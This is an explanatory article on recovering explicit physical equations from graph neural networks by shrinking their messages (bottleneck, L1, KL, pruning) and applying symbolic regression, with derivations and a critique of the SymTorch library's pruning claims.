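# Recovering Explicit Equations from Neural Networks by Sparsifying Their Components and Applying Symbolic Regression

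## What the method is and why it uses two kinds of model

Researchers can sometimes get an explicit equation out of a trained neural network by fitting a short formula to one part at a time. Each formula has at most a few dozen symbols, uses stated variables and operators, and has a stated accuracy. Most of the work so far comes from physics. A network learns to predict how a set of bodies moves, and one part of it computes how any two bodies affect each other. A search program then looks for an algebraic expression that reproduces that part's outputs. If the search succeeds, physicists can read the resulting force law, compare it with theory and apply it to bodies outside the original data.

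The search program performs symbolic regression, which means it looks through algebraic expressions for one that fits the data, with no functional form fixed in advance. In ordinary regression, someone first decides that the data lie along a straight line, for example, and the computer then finds the slope and the intercept. As Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, a symbolic regression program must find the form as well, by combining operators such as addition, division, sines and logarithms. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, counts Kepler's third law of planetary motion as an early case done by hand, since Kepler found it by looking for patterns in thirty years of Tycho Brahe's observations.

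A neural network is also a fitted function. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and applies a nonlinear function to the results, and the last layer produces a prediction. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match the data. Nobody has to guess the form of the function, because a large enough network can approximate almost any function. But the fitted function is encoded in so many weights that nobody can read it. Even two modest layers of 300 units each have 90,000 weights connecting them.

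Makke and Chawla (2022), in *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression*, compare three kinds of model on a small problem. The data list two electric charges q₁ and q₂, the distance r between them, and the force F. A linear fit, F = θ₀ + θ₁q₁ + θ₂q₂ + θ₃r, is easy to read but almost certainly wrong. A neural network would probably predict F very well but would not show a physicist why F takes those values. Ideally, symbolic regression would return Coulomb's law, F = kq₁q₂/r², with the right value of the constant k. This is realistic with three inputs but becomes difficult with many more.

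### A graph network for four bodies

Take four bodies that move in a plane and attract one another by gravity. Each has a mass, a position and a velocity, and the task is to predict each body's acceleration. In units where the gravitational constant is 1, Newton's answer for body 1 is

a₁ = m₂(r₂ − r₁)/|r₂ − r₁|³ + m₃(r₃ − r₁)/|r₃ − r₁|³ + m₄(r₄ − r₁)/|r₄ − r₁|³

where the r's are position vectors. (The cube in the denominator is still an inverse-square law, since the displacement on top contributes one power of distance.) The expression looks long, but it is one rule written out three times.

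A graph network has the same repetition built in. It is a neural network that represents objects as nodes and their interactions as edges, and it applies one learned function to every edge and another to every node. Four bodies make four nodes and twelve directed edges, because each body has an incoming edge from each of the other three. The calculation for body 1 runs as follows.

- The edge model, a small neural network, takes the features of body 1 and of one other body and outputs a message, which is a vector of numbers. It does this for each of the three other bodies, with the same weights every time.
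- The graph network adds up the three messages entry by entry.
- The node model, another small neural network, takes the features of body 1 together with the summed message and outputs the predicted acceleration.

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, point out that this design closely follows Newtonian mechanics. The message corresponds to the force, the sum of messages to the net force, and the node model to division by mass. The design is an inductive bias, meaning a restriction or preference, built into a model or its training, that favours some solutions over others. It makes the network apply a single rule to every pair of bodies and add up the results. The network must learn the rule itself, from training data that contain accelerations but no forces.

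It also does not guarantee that the messages will be forces. In the standard version of the 2020 network, a message had 100 entries, while a force in a plane has two components. With so many extra entries, the network can learn a distributed code, which represents a quantity across many units rather than in any single one. The network can also compute the forces in the node model instead. In *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe a network that does this, with an edge model that merely copies the sender's properties into the message. They call this cheating. Such a network would predict well for four bodies, but not once a fifth was added.

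Accurate predictions don't show that a network's messages mean anything. In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues tested how well a weighted sum of the true force components could account for the message entries that varied most, using a score where 1 is a perfect match. For the inverse-square law in a plane, a network with 100-entry messages scored 0.004, while one restricted to two entries scored 0.993. Both networks had the same prediction error on new simulations, 1.6 in the paper's units, but a formula fitted to the first network's messages would have had almost nothing to do with gravity.

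### The procedure

With that problem in view, the method comes down to four steps.

1. **Train a network with separable parts.** Each part that matters should be a component, which is to say a part with its own inputs and outputs, so that a formula can be fitted to it separately. In the four-body example the components are the edge model and the node model. They train together, on accelerations alone.
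2. **Make the messages small.** This happens during training. One way is a bottleneck, a message length fixed in advance at the number of dimensions the true quantity is known to have, such as two for forces in a plane. Another is an L1 penalty, a training cost proportional to the absolute size of the message entries, which drives most of them to zero.
3. **Fit a formula to each part.** The researcher runs the trained network, records what goes into the edge model and what comes out, and gives those records to a symbolic regression program. The 2020 experiments used 5,000 such records per fit. The program returns a Pareto front, the list of the most accurate formulas found at each level of complexity, where complexity is a count of the operators, constants and variables. The researcher picks one formula from the list and does the same for the node model.
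4. **Put the formulas back and refit the constants.** The formulas replace the neural components, and the researcher adjusts their constants against the original data. The refit is there because errors pile up: the network only approximates the data, and the formula only approximates the network.

For the inverse-square law in three dimensions, step 3 gave Cranmer and colleagues this expression for one entry of the message:

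(0.021 m₂Δx − 0.077 m₂Δy)/r³

Here m₂ is the mass of the sending body, Δx and Δy are displacements between the two bodies, and r is the distance. The sender's mass and the cube of the distance are where Newton's law puts them. The receiver's mass is missing, as it should be in a formula for acceleration, because gravity accelerates heavy and light bodies alike. The two odd-looking coefficients appear because nothing ties the axes of the message to the x and y axes of the simulation, so each entry comes out as some mixture of force components. (That the mixture should be a simple weighted sum follows from the adding-up of messages, by an argument that belongs with the choice of network.)

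Cranmer and colleagues added a way of preparing problems for symbolic regression, and they say explicitly that it is not a new kind of symbolic regression. They used an existing program, Eureqa, for most of their formulas and their own program, PySR, for a controlled comparison. They expected other programs to do about as well.

### Why not search the raw data?

Symbolic regression could in principle search for a formula for the acceleration directly from the masses, positions and velocities of all four bodies, without training a neural network first.

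One obstacle is the number of possible formulas. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) note in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* that with M possible symbols there are M^L strings of length L. If the pull between two bodies takes ten symbols from an alphabet of ten, there are 10^10 strings of that length, which is large but not hopeless to search. Newton's expression for the force on one of four bodies repeats the pull three times, so it needs at least thirty symbols, and there are 10^30 strings of that length. The alphabet would also have to grow, since every extra body has its own mass and coordinates.

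The other obstacle is that symbolic regression can't improve a formula's structure through small adjustments. When training a neural network, a computer can calculate which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and do this for all the weights at once. Changing x + y to x × y is a discrete step, so a symbolic regression program has to try expressions and test how well they fit, usually with a genetic algorithm that mutates and recombines the better ones. Lemos and colleagues estimate that this kind of search takes orders of magnitude longer than fitting a network. The method therefore uses a network to handle the many inputs and reduce the task to a small problem for symbolic regression.

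Cranmer and colleagues give a counting example that shows how much the cutting saves. Each data point pairs a single number z with a time series of 100 steps, and each step holds five numbers, so there are 500 inputs. The true rule applies a function g to each step, adds up the 100 results, and applies a function f to the total:

z = f(g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x₁₀₀))

In their example, g adds the exponential of one of the five numbers to the cosine of twice another, and f squares the total. Neither function is complicated. Suppose the search has to consider a billion (10^9) candidates for each. The data contain z and the inputs but not the output of g, so a candidate for g can only be scored together with a candidate for f. Every g has to be tried with every f, which makes 10^9 × 10^9 = 10^18 combinations.

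A network with the same structure solves this problem, because after training we can run its version of g on its own and record the outputs, which supply the missing column of data. We can then test candidates for g against that column and candidates for f against another, which reduces the total to two billion. At a million formulas a second, this takes a little over half an hour, while the joint search would take more than 30,000 years.

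A genetic algorithm does not try every candidate, so 10^18 indicates how rare the right answer is among the candidates, not how long a particular program would run. The count also understates the difficulty of the joint search, because it assumes that the overall form (a function of a sum) is already known. The saving depends on whether a short formula can describe the network's g. If the network has spread g over a hundred entries in a distributed code, there may be no short formula to find for the new column, which is why step 2 comes before step 3.

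Cranmer and colleagues also tried the direct route as a control. They gave Eureqa the features of every particle in their simulations, with no network in between, and let it run until it converged. For a system of six bodies under an inverse-square force, one of its answers for the acceleration of body 2 along the x axis was

0.426/(367y₄ − 1470) + 2.88×10⁵x₁/(2.08×10³y₄ + 446y₄²) − 5.98×10⁻⁵x₆ − 109x₁

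where the subscripts number the bodies. There are no masses in it. Bodies 3 and 5 have no influence at all. The position of body 2 is missing too, although the pull on a body plainly depends on where that body is. Cranmer and colleagues call the equation meaningless and report that all of Eureqa's solutions for the raw systems fitted very poorly.

Eureqa solved 71 of 100 equations from textbook physics when Udrescu and Tegmark tested it in *AI Feynman* (2019), with at most two hours of computing time per equation. A system of six bodies in a plane is a different sort of problem, with thirty inputs if each body has a mass, two coordinates and two velocity components.

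However, the control did not compare the two searches on quite equal terms. When Cranmer and colleagues fitted formulas to the edge model, they supplied the displacements and the distance between the two bodies. By their description, the raw search received only the features of the separate particles, so it would have had to construct five distances before it could express the force on body 2. Part of the gap may therefore come from better variables, though the network helped with those too, because with only two bodies it is obvious which distance to supply. Cranmer and colleagues also print only one failed equation, without an error figure. The control agrees with the counting argument but is weaker evidence.

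### How the method developed

Programs that look for equations in data go back to the 1970s. The best known early one, Patrick Langley's BACON, rediscovered several physical laws by checking whether ratios or products of measured quantities stayed constant. According to King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, BACON mattered less for the laws than for showing that a machine could do part of the work of forming them. John Koza popularised evolving formulas by genetic programming in the 1990s, and in 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson created the program now known as Eureqa, which rediscovered large parts of classical mechanics (*Scientists in silico?*, 2017). The work combining symbolic regression with graph networks began with the 2019 workshop paper, in which Cranmer and colleagues trained on six-body simulations, fixed the message length at the dimension of the force, and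 recovered a 1/r force law from the messages. The 2020 paper added the L1 penalty, which removes the need to know that dimension beforehand. It also extended the method to more kinds of force and to energies, and produced a new formula for the concentration of dark matter in a simulated universe. In 2022 Lemos and colleagues used recorded motions of the solar system instead of simulations and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, packaged the procedure as a software library that can wrap any component of a network written in PyTorch, a widely used programming framework.

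The method is now applied to problems well beyond falling bodies. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) uses messages of only one or two numbers to look for partial differential equations, which describe how things like heat or a fluid change over space and time. Yao, Reuter and Xu (2026), in *Graph Symbolic Distillation*, apply a related procedure to chemistry and materials. One of their targets is the energy change when a molecule dissolves in water. The model they chose for it was far more complex than Coulomb's law, with 220 coefficients and correction terms before a further round of compression.

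When symbolic regression finds no good equation, the search program may not be at fault. Tan and colleagues warn that a network without suitable restrictions may spread one function across several components, so that no component has a meaningful formula of its own. Bartlett and colleagues caution that systems with many interacting variables may not have a simple equation at all. The 2020 paper shows that the search can succeed for a variety of physical systems and argues that a strong inductive bias makes success more likely, but it makes no general claim about when the search will succeed.

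## Choosing a network whose parts stand for separate quantities

The first step is to choose a network that can compute each physical quantity in only one place. An ordinary network that takes a whole four-body system as one list of inputs doesn't do this. Tan and colleagues describe each body by six numbers (two coordinates, two velocity components, a charge and a mass), so the list would have 24. Every unit in the first layer can mix all 24, and the computation of body 3's pull on body 1 may be spread over hundreds of units that also help compute every other pull. A researcher would then have no inputs and outputs for that pull alone, and so nothing to fit a formula to.

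A graph network prevents much of this by limiting what each part receives. The edge model receives data on only two bodies at a time, so it cannot compute a net force. The sum has no adjustable weights, and the node model does not receive the other bodies as inputs. These limits match the way Newtonian mechanics separates pairwise force, net force and acceleration. If the messages are short, anything that depends on two particular bodies has to come from the edge model, because the node model no longer has the individual senders' data.

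With long messages this breaks down. The network that cheats by copying each sender's properties into its message looks at first as if it shouldn't work, since the sum ought to scramble the copies. It needn't. Take bodies of equal mass on a line, with two senders at positions x₂ and x₃, and let the edge model send two numbers, x and x². The receiver gets the totals S = x₂ + x₃ and Q = x₂² + x₃². The product x₂x₃ equals (S² − Q)/2, so the two positions are the roots of

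t² − St + (S² − Q)/2 = 0

and the node model can recover both and work out the forces by itself. A third sender defeats this scheme, because two totals don't determine three positions. Adding x³ to the message would rescue it, and a message with 100 entries has room for a great deal of this.

In 2019, Cranmer and colleagues trained networks with various message lengths on four-body and six-body systems under an inverse-square force in three dimensions, then tested them with different numbers of bodies. When the messages had more than three entries, the error rose sharply as they added bodies. Networks with two- or three-entry messages generalized better. They attributed the failures to networks that had "presumably" split the force calculation between the edge model and the node model, a tentative explanation because the test measured errors and did not examine the networks' internal calculations.

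### The derivation

There is a short argument that messages with as many entries as a force has dimensions must be the forces, up to a linear transformation. Cranmer and colleagues called it non-rigorous in 2019 and rough in 2020, and Tan and colleagues repeat it in 2026. It considers one receiving body with state v (its mass, position, velocity and so on), where fₖ is the force from sender k, eₖ is the message along that edge, and φ is the node model.

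1. Forces add up, so the net force on the body is Σfₖ.
2. Assume that the network predicts perfectly for any number of bodies. Then, ignoring the receiver's mass, φ(v, Σeₖ) = Σfₖ.
3. "Any number" includes a single sender, so φ(v, eₖ) = fₖ.
4. Substituting line 3 into line 2 gives φ(v, Σeₖ) = Σφ(v, eₖ). The node model is additive: applying it to a sum of messages gives the same result as applying it to each message and adding up.
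5. An additive function is linear, so for a given v the node model multiplies the summed message by some matrix A.
6. If A has an inverse, then eₖ = A⁻¹fₖ, and each message is a linear transformation of a force.

This is why the message entry recovered for the inverse-square law was a weighted sum of force components rather than a more complicated expression. But several of the lines hold only under additional, unstated conditions.

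Line 5 requires some regularity, because some highly irregular functions on the real numbers are additive but not linear. Continuity excludes them, and the node models here are continuous because they consist of weighted sums and ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Line 5 also requires the messages to fill a region of the message space, since training constrains the node model only at sums of messages that the edge model can produce. Messages with two entries can fill a region of the plane, but messages with 100 entries can't fill a region of their space, because two particles with six features each supply only twelve numbers to vary. A node model can then be far from linear and still fit its data, as the scheme with x and x² shows.

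For line 6, Cranmer and colleagues state that the node model becomes invertible once the message has the same dimension as the output. Equal dimensions alone don't guarantee this, because a 2 × 2 matrix can map the whole plane onto a line. But a network with such a matrix could not predict accelerations in every direction, so perfect prediction rules out such a matrix, provided that the training data contain forces in every direction. When the message has 100 entries, the node model has no inverse. Many different messages then lead to the same acceleration, and the edge model can add anything to a message as long as the addition doesn't affect the node model's output.

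No trained network predicts perfectly. Tan and colleagues' bottleneck network had a mean error of 0.25 for the 1/r law, where the standard deviation was about 9.4, and of 25 for the 1/r² law, where it was about 314. The derivation doesn't limit how far messages can stray from linear when predictions are off by that much, so this has to be tested by experiment. Cranmer and colleagues (2020) compared messages with true force components in bottleneck networks for eight systems: charges, springs, and 1/r and 1/r² forces, each in two and three dimensions. The scores ranged from 0.947 for charges in two dimensions to a perfect 1.000. Near-perfect prediction was evidently enough for the messages to be close to linear.

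### A fixed number of bodies

Line 3 has a more serious problem, because nothing in the training data makes φ(v, eₖ) equal to fₖ. Researchers trained each network on a fixed number of bodies (four or six in the 2019 particle experiments, four or eight in 2020, and four in 2026). In a four-body system every node receives three messages, so the node model never gets just one message during training. The derivation therefore can't rely on line 3, and how much of the rest still holds depends on the number of bodies.

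With two bodies, no amount of data can determine how the messages encode the force, because each node receives only one message and the network only has to satisfy φ(v, e) = f. The edge model could send the cube of each force component and the node model could take cube roots, and any other invertible recoding would work as well.

With three bodies, each node receives two messages, and the sum between the edge model and the node model starts to matter. Hold the receiver fixed and suppose that two different senders produce the same message but different accelerations. Pair each of them in turn with the same second sender. The summed message is the same both times while the correct answer differs, so the network must be wrong at least once. In a network that makes no errors, then, the message determines the acceleration. Write F(e) for the acceleration that goes with message e, and G(s) for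 the node model's output when the summed message is s. The network has to satisfy

F(e₂) + F(e₃) = G(e₂ + e₃)

for every pair of messages that can occur. This is a case of Pexider's equation, f(u) + g(v) = h(u + v), which generalises the additivity condition in line 4 by allowing three different functions.

If F and G are smooth, the solution takes two lines. Differentiating with respect to e₂ gives F′(e₂) = G′(e₂ + e₃), and differentiating with respect to e₃ gives F′(e₃) = G′(e₂ + e₃). So F has the same slope at e₂ as at e₃, whichever two messages those are, and a function with the same slope everywhere is linear apart from a constant:

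F(e) = Ae + b and G(s) = As + 2b

With four bodies the argument is the same, with the third sender held still, and G(s) = As + 3b.

The smooth argument does not quite cover ReLU networks, which have kinks, but other theorems do. *Equivariant Perturbation in Gomory and Johnson's Infinite Group Problem* (Basu, Hildebrand and Köppe, 2014) proves a result for use in integer programming that applies here. Bounded functions satisfying Pexider's equation on a full-dimensional convex set of pairs (u, v) are linear plus a constant, all with the same slope, in the interior of the regions those pairs cover. The set of possible messages may not be convex. *Characterizations of derivations* (2019) gives the general solution, an additive function plus constants, when the set of pairs is open and connected. Continuity then makes the additive function linear, as before. F is continuous because the node model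 is, since F(e₂) = G(e₂ + e₃) − F(e₃) with e₃ held fixed.

So most of the 2020 conclusion holds for networks trained on three or more bodies, given short messages and accurate predictions. The one difference is the constant. The original derivation leaves no room for it, but the formulas in the same paper have it: Cranmer and colleagues list the expected form of each message entry as a weighted sum of force components "+ b", with b a learned constant. The clearest example is a force that switches off when two bodies are less than 2 apart. The recovered entry was

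IF(r > 2, 0.15rΔy + 0.19rΔx, 0) − 0.038

where IF returns the middle expression when r exceeds 2 and zero otherwise. Two bodies at a distance of 1 exert no force on each other, yet the edge model still outputs about −0.038. The node model can subtract three times that amount (in a four-body system) and still get the acceleration right.

An offset does cause trouble when the number of bodies changes. A node model trained on four bodies computes As + 3b, while a fifth body calls for As + 4b, so every body added leaves the prediction off by another b. For one 1/r network from 2020, a fitted entry was

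(4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238

The two coefficients give a scale of about 16, so an offset of 0.238 in the message corresponds to an acceleration of roughly 0.015, compared with the network's prediction error of 0.069. Adding one body would therefore hardly matter, though adding twenty might. Training one network on a mixture of four-body and eight-body systems should remove the offset b, since 3b and 7b are equal only if b is zero.

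### What the data leave open

Acceleration data cannot determine several features of a message, including the offset and the matrix. A network can rotate, stretch or shear its messages, and the node model can undo the change, so the predictions stay exactly the same. The 1/r entry above is 16 times the acceleration along an axis about 16 degrees from the negative x axis, and neither number is related to gravity. Another training run could produce a different axis and scale, so a physicist who wants the strength of the force must also account for the node model.

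This explains some of the clutter in recovered formulas. In 2026 Tan and colleagues published all eleven formulas that the search returned for one message entry under the 1/r² law. Ten end in "+ 0.08", and the simplest is just 0.08. A reader who didn't expect an offset might mistake it for a small extra force acting at every distance.

The matrix can also vary from one receiver to another, because the node model has the receiver's state v among its inputs. (The 2020 paper covers this with the phrase "conditioned on vᵢ".) The axes of the message could therefore turn as the receiver moves across the plane without changing any prediction. The matrix doesn't seem to have varied much with position, since a single weighted sum fitted the messages of all receivers so well. However, it did vary with the receiver's mass, which is also part of v.

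By ignoring mass, the 2020 derivation treats the network's output as a force. The actual output is an acceleration, which is the net force divided by the receiver's mass m₁. The edge model can compute forces and leave the node model to divide their sum by m₁, or it can compute accelerations directly and leave the node model only to pass on their sum. Tan and colleagues note that the two are mathematically equivalent and list this as a limitation of the method. They use it to explain why m₁ is missing from every formula they recovered for the 1/r and 1/r² laws.

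The same thing had happened in the earlier papers. In 2019 Cranmer and colleagues wrote the "true force" of the 1/r law as m₂r̂/r (r̂ is the unit vector between the bodies), which is the force per unit of receiver mass. Their 2020 linear fits for that law must use the same convention, because the simulated masses vary widely and messages without m₁ could not score 1.000 against a force that contains m₁.

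Equivalence explains why m₁ can be missing, but not why it is missing every time. The table compares three laws, giving the size of the force and acceleration without constant factors and rounding the coefficients in the formulas.

| Law | Force on body 1 | Acceleration of body 1 | Recovered message entry | Edge model computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/r attraction | m₁m₂/r | m₂/r | (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238 (Cranmer and colleagues) | acceleration |
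| Spring | r − 1 | (r − 1)/m₁ | (1/r − 1.00)(0.89Δy + 1.86Δx) + 0.03 (Tan and colleagues) | force |
| Charges | q₁q₂/r² | q₁q₂/(m₁r²) | q₁q₂(Δx − 0.03)/((r + 0.04)r²) + 0.09 (Tan and colleagues) | force |

In each case the edge model computes the version that doesn't include m₁, which may be easier to learn. Under the 1/r law, a network that computed forces would have to multiply by m₁ in the edge model and divide by it again in the node model. For springs and charges, the network has to divide by m₁ at some point, and the node model can do this once per body, while the edge model would have to do it for every pair. This explanation doesn't fully fit the charges, though, because the node model also has q₁ among its inputs. The edge model could therefore have left q₁ out and sent only the other particle's electric field, but it kept q₁, and neither paper discusses why.

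The 1/r entry is missing a mass, which matters if the formula is read as a law of force. Because the formula is not symmetric in the two masses, a heavy body would pull a light one harder than the light one pulls back, contrary to Newton's third law. Multiplying by m₁ restores the symmetry, but accelerations alone give no reason to do so. Lemos and colleagues, working on the solar system, solved this problem by building Newton's laws into the network.

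### Adding up energies instead of forces

Force is not the only quantity in mechanics that adds up. Energy does too, and a single number describes it, with no axes to rotate. In the Hamiltonian form of mechanics, a function H gives the total energy of a system in terms of its positions q and momenta p, and the motion follows from the slopes of H:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For bodies under gravity, with the gravitational constant set to 1, H is the sum of the kinetic energies p²/2m, minus m₁m₂/r for each pair.

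Earlier Hamiltonian graph networks learned H as a whole. They added up long encodings of the bodies, and a further network turned the total into one number for the energy. No part of such a network has to stand for the energy of a particular pair. Cranmer and colleagues changed this in 2020 with what they call a Flattened Hamiltonian Graph Network, or FlatHGN, which adds up energies directly:

H = Σ H_self(vᵢ) + Σ H_pair(vᵢ, vⱼ)

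A small network, H_self, computes one number for each body, and another, H_pair, computes one number for each edge. Training them involves differentiating the total of these numbers, using Hamilton's equations to predict the motion, and adjusting the weights of both networks to reduce the error. Each message now has only one entry, so there is no message length to choose and there are no extra entries to shrink.

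This version also deals with the missing mass, at least in principle. The slope of the pair energy with respect to each body's position gives the force on that body. Because the same function gives both forces and no later step can supply a missing mass, the function for gravity has to contain both masses.

Cranmer and colleagues report that FlatHGN was broadly comparable in accuracy to the graph network with an L1 penalty, although the results varied by system. In three dimensions, its error was a ninth as large for springs (0.010 against 0.090) but almost four times as large for charges (3.5 against 0.94). Hamilton's equations keep the total energy constant when H does not change with time, so they are poorly suited to systems with friction. Even so, FlatHGN's error for damped springs in two dimensions was only slightly higher than that of the L1 network (0.35 against 0.30).

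The paper reports that the method can extract potential energies for all of its problems, and gives the formula for one of them, the charged particles:

H_pair ≈ 0.0019q₁q₂/r − 0.0112 − 0.00143q₁ − 0.00112q₁q₂

The first term is the Coulomb potential. The other three do not affect the motion, although they are not small. At a distance of 1, the constant 0.0112 is about six times the size of the Coulomb term. These three terms contain no positions or momenta, and the particles' charges never change, so the terms drop out of Hamilton's equations. H_pair could include any function of the charges and masses without changing the motion. Physicists use the same freedom when they choose the zero of potential energy, except that here the zero can differ for every combination of charges and masses.

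The coefficient 0.0019 is harder to explain. Hamilton's equations fix the scale of H, since doubling the energy doubles every force. The simulated potential was q₁q₂/r, so the expected coefficient is 1, or 0.5 if the sum includes each pair twice, once for each direction. A rescaling of the training data could explain the remaining difference, but the paper mentions none and treats the coefficient as arbitrary. The formula therefore supports the claim that the network learned the right form of the potential, but not the claim that it learned the right strength.

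H_pair can also include energy that belongs to single bodies. In a four-body system, each body belongs to six directed edges, three incoming and three outgoing. If H_self omits the kinetic energy p²/2m and H_pair adds p²/12m for each of its two bodies, the total is unchanged. A formula fitted to H_pair would then contain kinetic terms unrelated to the interaction. Cranmer and colleagues discourage this by penalizing H_pair during training.

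This freedom rules out the simple check that worked for forces. Comparing a message with a weighted sum of the true force components can show whether the message contains a force. The same comparison between H_pair and the true potential could fail even if the network had learned the physics correctly, because the extra function of charges and masses in H_pair can take any form. Cranmer and colleagues therefore had to use symbolic regression to find the whole expression before they could tell which terms affect the motion.

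## Reducing the messages to a few readable components

FlatHGN sends one number along each edge, so its messages can't be any shorter. The standard graph network sends 100, and the argument that messages must be weighted sums of force components doesn't hold for messages that long. In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues compared three ways to shorten the messages, and Tan and colleagues added a fourth in 2026.

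### What goes wrong in a long message

A long message can contain the force exactly even if its individual entries have no simple formulas. For bodies on a line, the force f is a single number. The edge model could send two entries, f + h and f − h, where h is any function of the two bodies. When the node model adds the entries and halves the result, h cancels and the prediction is exact. But symbolic regression works on one entry at a time, so it has to find a formula for f + h, and h may not have a short formula.

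The usual score for readability is R², the share of an entry's variance that a weighted sum of the true force components accounts for. If h varies independently of f with ten times its standard deviation, the force accounts for 1/101 of the variance of either entry, so R² is about 0.01.

When a message has 100 entries and the forces lie in a plane, a linear node model uses only two weighted sums of the entries. The message can therefore vary in 98 independent directions without changing any prediction. It varies in those directions from the start, because an untrained edge model outputs 100 random mixtures of its hidden units. Training on prediction error doesn't push the model to remove this variation, since removing it would not reduce the error.

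Picking out the "most important" entries doesn't solve this. Cranmer and colleagues chose the entries with the largest standard deviation, but in a network with no penalty an entry can vary a great deal without the node model making any use of it. For one unrestricted network, trained on a 1/r force in three dimensions, the search returned

(0.041 + m₂ IF(Δz > 0, 0.021, 0.067))/r

A correct entry would be m₂ times a weighted sum of Δx, Δy and Δz, divided by r². The size of the acceleration, m₂/r, is recognisable in the formula, but the direction is reduced to one of two constants, depending only on the sign of Δz.

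A regression in the other direction, from all 100 entries to the true force, would recover f in the example above. But this requires knowing the true force, so it only works for researchers who don't need the method.

### Four ways to shorten the message

The graph networks in the 2020 comparison all minimise a total of the form

L = L_v + α₁L_e + α₂L_n

where L_v is the mean absolute error of the predicted accelerations, L_e is a cost on the messages, and L_n is the sum of the squared weights, with α₂ = 10⁻⁸. The standard network has 100 entries and no L_e.

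A bottleneck has no L_e either. Its messages have only two or three entries, which leaves no spare directions for h. The number of entries is easy to choose for forces, but not for an influence that nobody has yet described.

With the L1 penalty, the messages keep all 100 entries, and L_e is the sum of the entries' absolute values, averaged over the edges, with α₁ = 0.01. The penalty pushes every entry towards zero equally, while the prediction error counteracts this push only in proportion to the weight the node model gives the entry. Entries with little weight therefore shrink to near zero, and the node model comes to rely on the others.

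Cranmer and colleagues also trained an L1 network on the dark matter problem, where they did not know the right number of components. One message entry had a standard deviation of about 10⁻² and the other 99 were below 10⁻⁸, so it was clear which entry to fit.

The network can lower the L1 penalty without removing any message entries. The edge model can make every entry a thousand times smaller, and the node model can multiply them by a thousand again. Only the tiny penalty on the weights discourages this. This rescaling may explain why the L1 penalty did so little harm to accuracy. The L1 network had a lower test error than the bottleneck in 9 of 12 simulated systems. Cranmer and colleagues attribute the difference to limited training time. They speculate that it may be related to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network is easier to train because it is more likely to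 contain a small one with favorable starting weights.

The KL penalty closes the loophole by adding noise. Its edge model has 200 outputs, a mean μ and a log variance log σ² for each of 100 entries, and the network draws every entry at random from the corresponding normal distribution before it adds up the messages. The cost, averaged over edges, is

L_e = Σ ½(μ² + σ² − log σ²)

with α₁ = 1. Apart from a constant, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between each entry's distribution and a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An entry that carries no information can settle at μ = 0 and σ = 1, which is pure noise and costs the least. An entry that carries a signal needs means that vary by much more than σ, and this costs something however the network scales its messages.

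A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose D entries carry the force, each with a signal ρ times as large as its noise. For large ρ, the cheapest way to achieve this costs about log ρ per entry, plus a constant. The noise causes a prediction error of c/ρ, where c depends on the force law. Training then minimises

c/ρ + D log ρ

which is smallest when c/ρ = D. So the error should settle near 2 in a plane and near 3 in space, almost regardless of the force. For springs, damped springs and the force that switches off at short distances, the KL networks had errors of 1.7, 1.5 and 1.8 in a plane and 3.8, 3.3 and 4.2 in space. The standard networks' errors on the same systems ran from 0.047 to 0.41. The calculation ignores a good deal (the 1/r law gave 3.5 in both cases), but it suggests that the weight of 1 caused most of the inaccuracy. A smaller weight should reduce the error in proportion,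 although Cranmer and colleagues report no such trial.

In pruning, the 2026 method, Tan and colleagues start with a long message and switch entries off during training, without using a penalty term. They pass 10,240 random validation examples through the edge model, measure how much each entry varies, and replace the least variable ones with zero. The cuts follow a cosine schedule and end 65% of the way through training.

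Variance is a poor indicator of which message entries an unpenalised network uses, but this matters less with pruning because the network keeps training after each step, and any two remaining entries can represent a force in a plane. For the last third of its training, a pruned network is effectively a bottleneck network.

### Who sets the final length in pruning?

In SymTorch, the user decides how many message entries remain after pruning. The function that sets up pruning requires a value called target_dim, which has no default. The schedule reduces the number of active entries to that value and holds it there. At each cut, the program keeps the entries with the largest standard deviations, as many as the schedule allows. It never checks the prediction error or looks for a gap in the standard deviations. The source code therefore does not support Tan and colleagues' claim that pruning has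 an advantage over the bottleneck because it doesn't require the dimension of the system beforehand. Nor does it support their description of pruning as "automatically discovering the optimal dimension". SymTorch's documentation says that pruning automatically identifies the less important outputs, which is accurate because the program selects which ones to remove.

An example in SymTorch's *Pruning Demo* makes the difference plain. The target is

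y = 2.5x₀² − 1.3 sin x₄

and the network has a first part with 32 outputs and a second part that only takes a weighted sum of them. The user asks for two outputs. The number of active outputs falls to 18, 11, 6, 4 and finally 2 over the first 50 rounds of training, and the error does not rise. But one output would have been enough, because the first part could have computed y itself. Pruning kept two because the user had asked for two. The search then gave these formulas for them:

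−9.18x₀² + (x₀ + 3.79) sin x₄

9.05x₀² + 0.23x₀x₄ − 4.99 sin x₄

Each is roughly a multiple of y, with a leftover term that isn't in the target.

Tan and colleagues write that pruning in the particle experiments continues until the message length matches the system's dimension. The walkthrough in SymTorch's *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs* confirms that the pruned networks end with two entries, like the bottleneck networks. A user could look for the right number by pruning to several lengths and seeing where the error jumps, but the software doesn't do this.

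| Method | Message during training | Cost on messages | Number of components | Entries to fit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 2 or 3 entries | none | user supplies it | all of them |
| L1 | 100 entries | 0.01 × sum of absolute values | penalty can reveal it | largest standard deviation |
| KL | 100 entries, each with a mean and a variance | 1 × divergence from a standard normal | penalty can reveal it | largest divergence |
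| Pruning | long at first, then 2 entries | none | user supplies it | those still active |

In the particle experiments, the researchers used the known dimension even for L1 and KL, by examining the top two message entries in two-dimensional systems and the top three in three-dimensional systems.

### The charged particles

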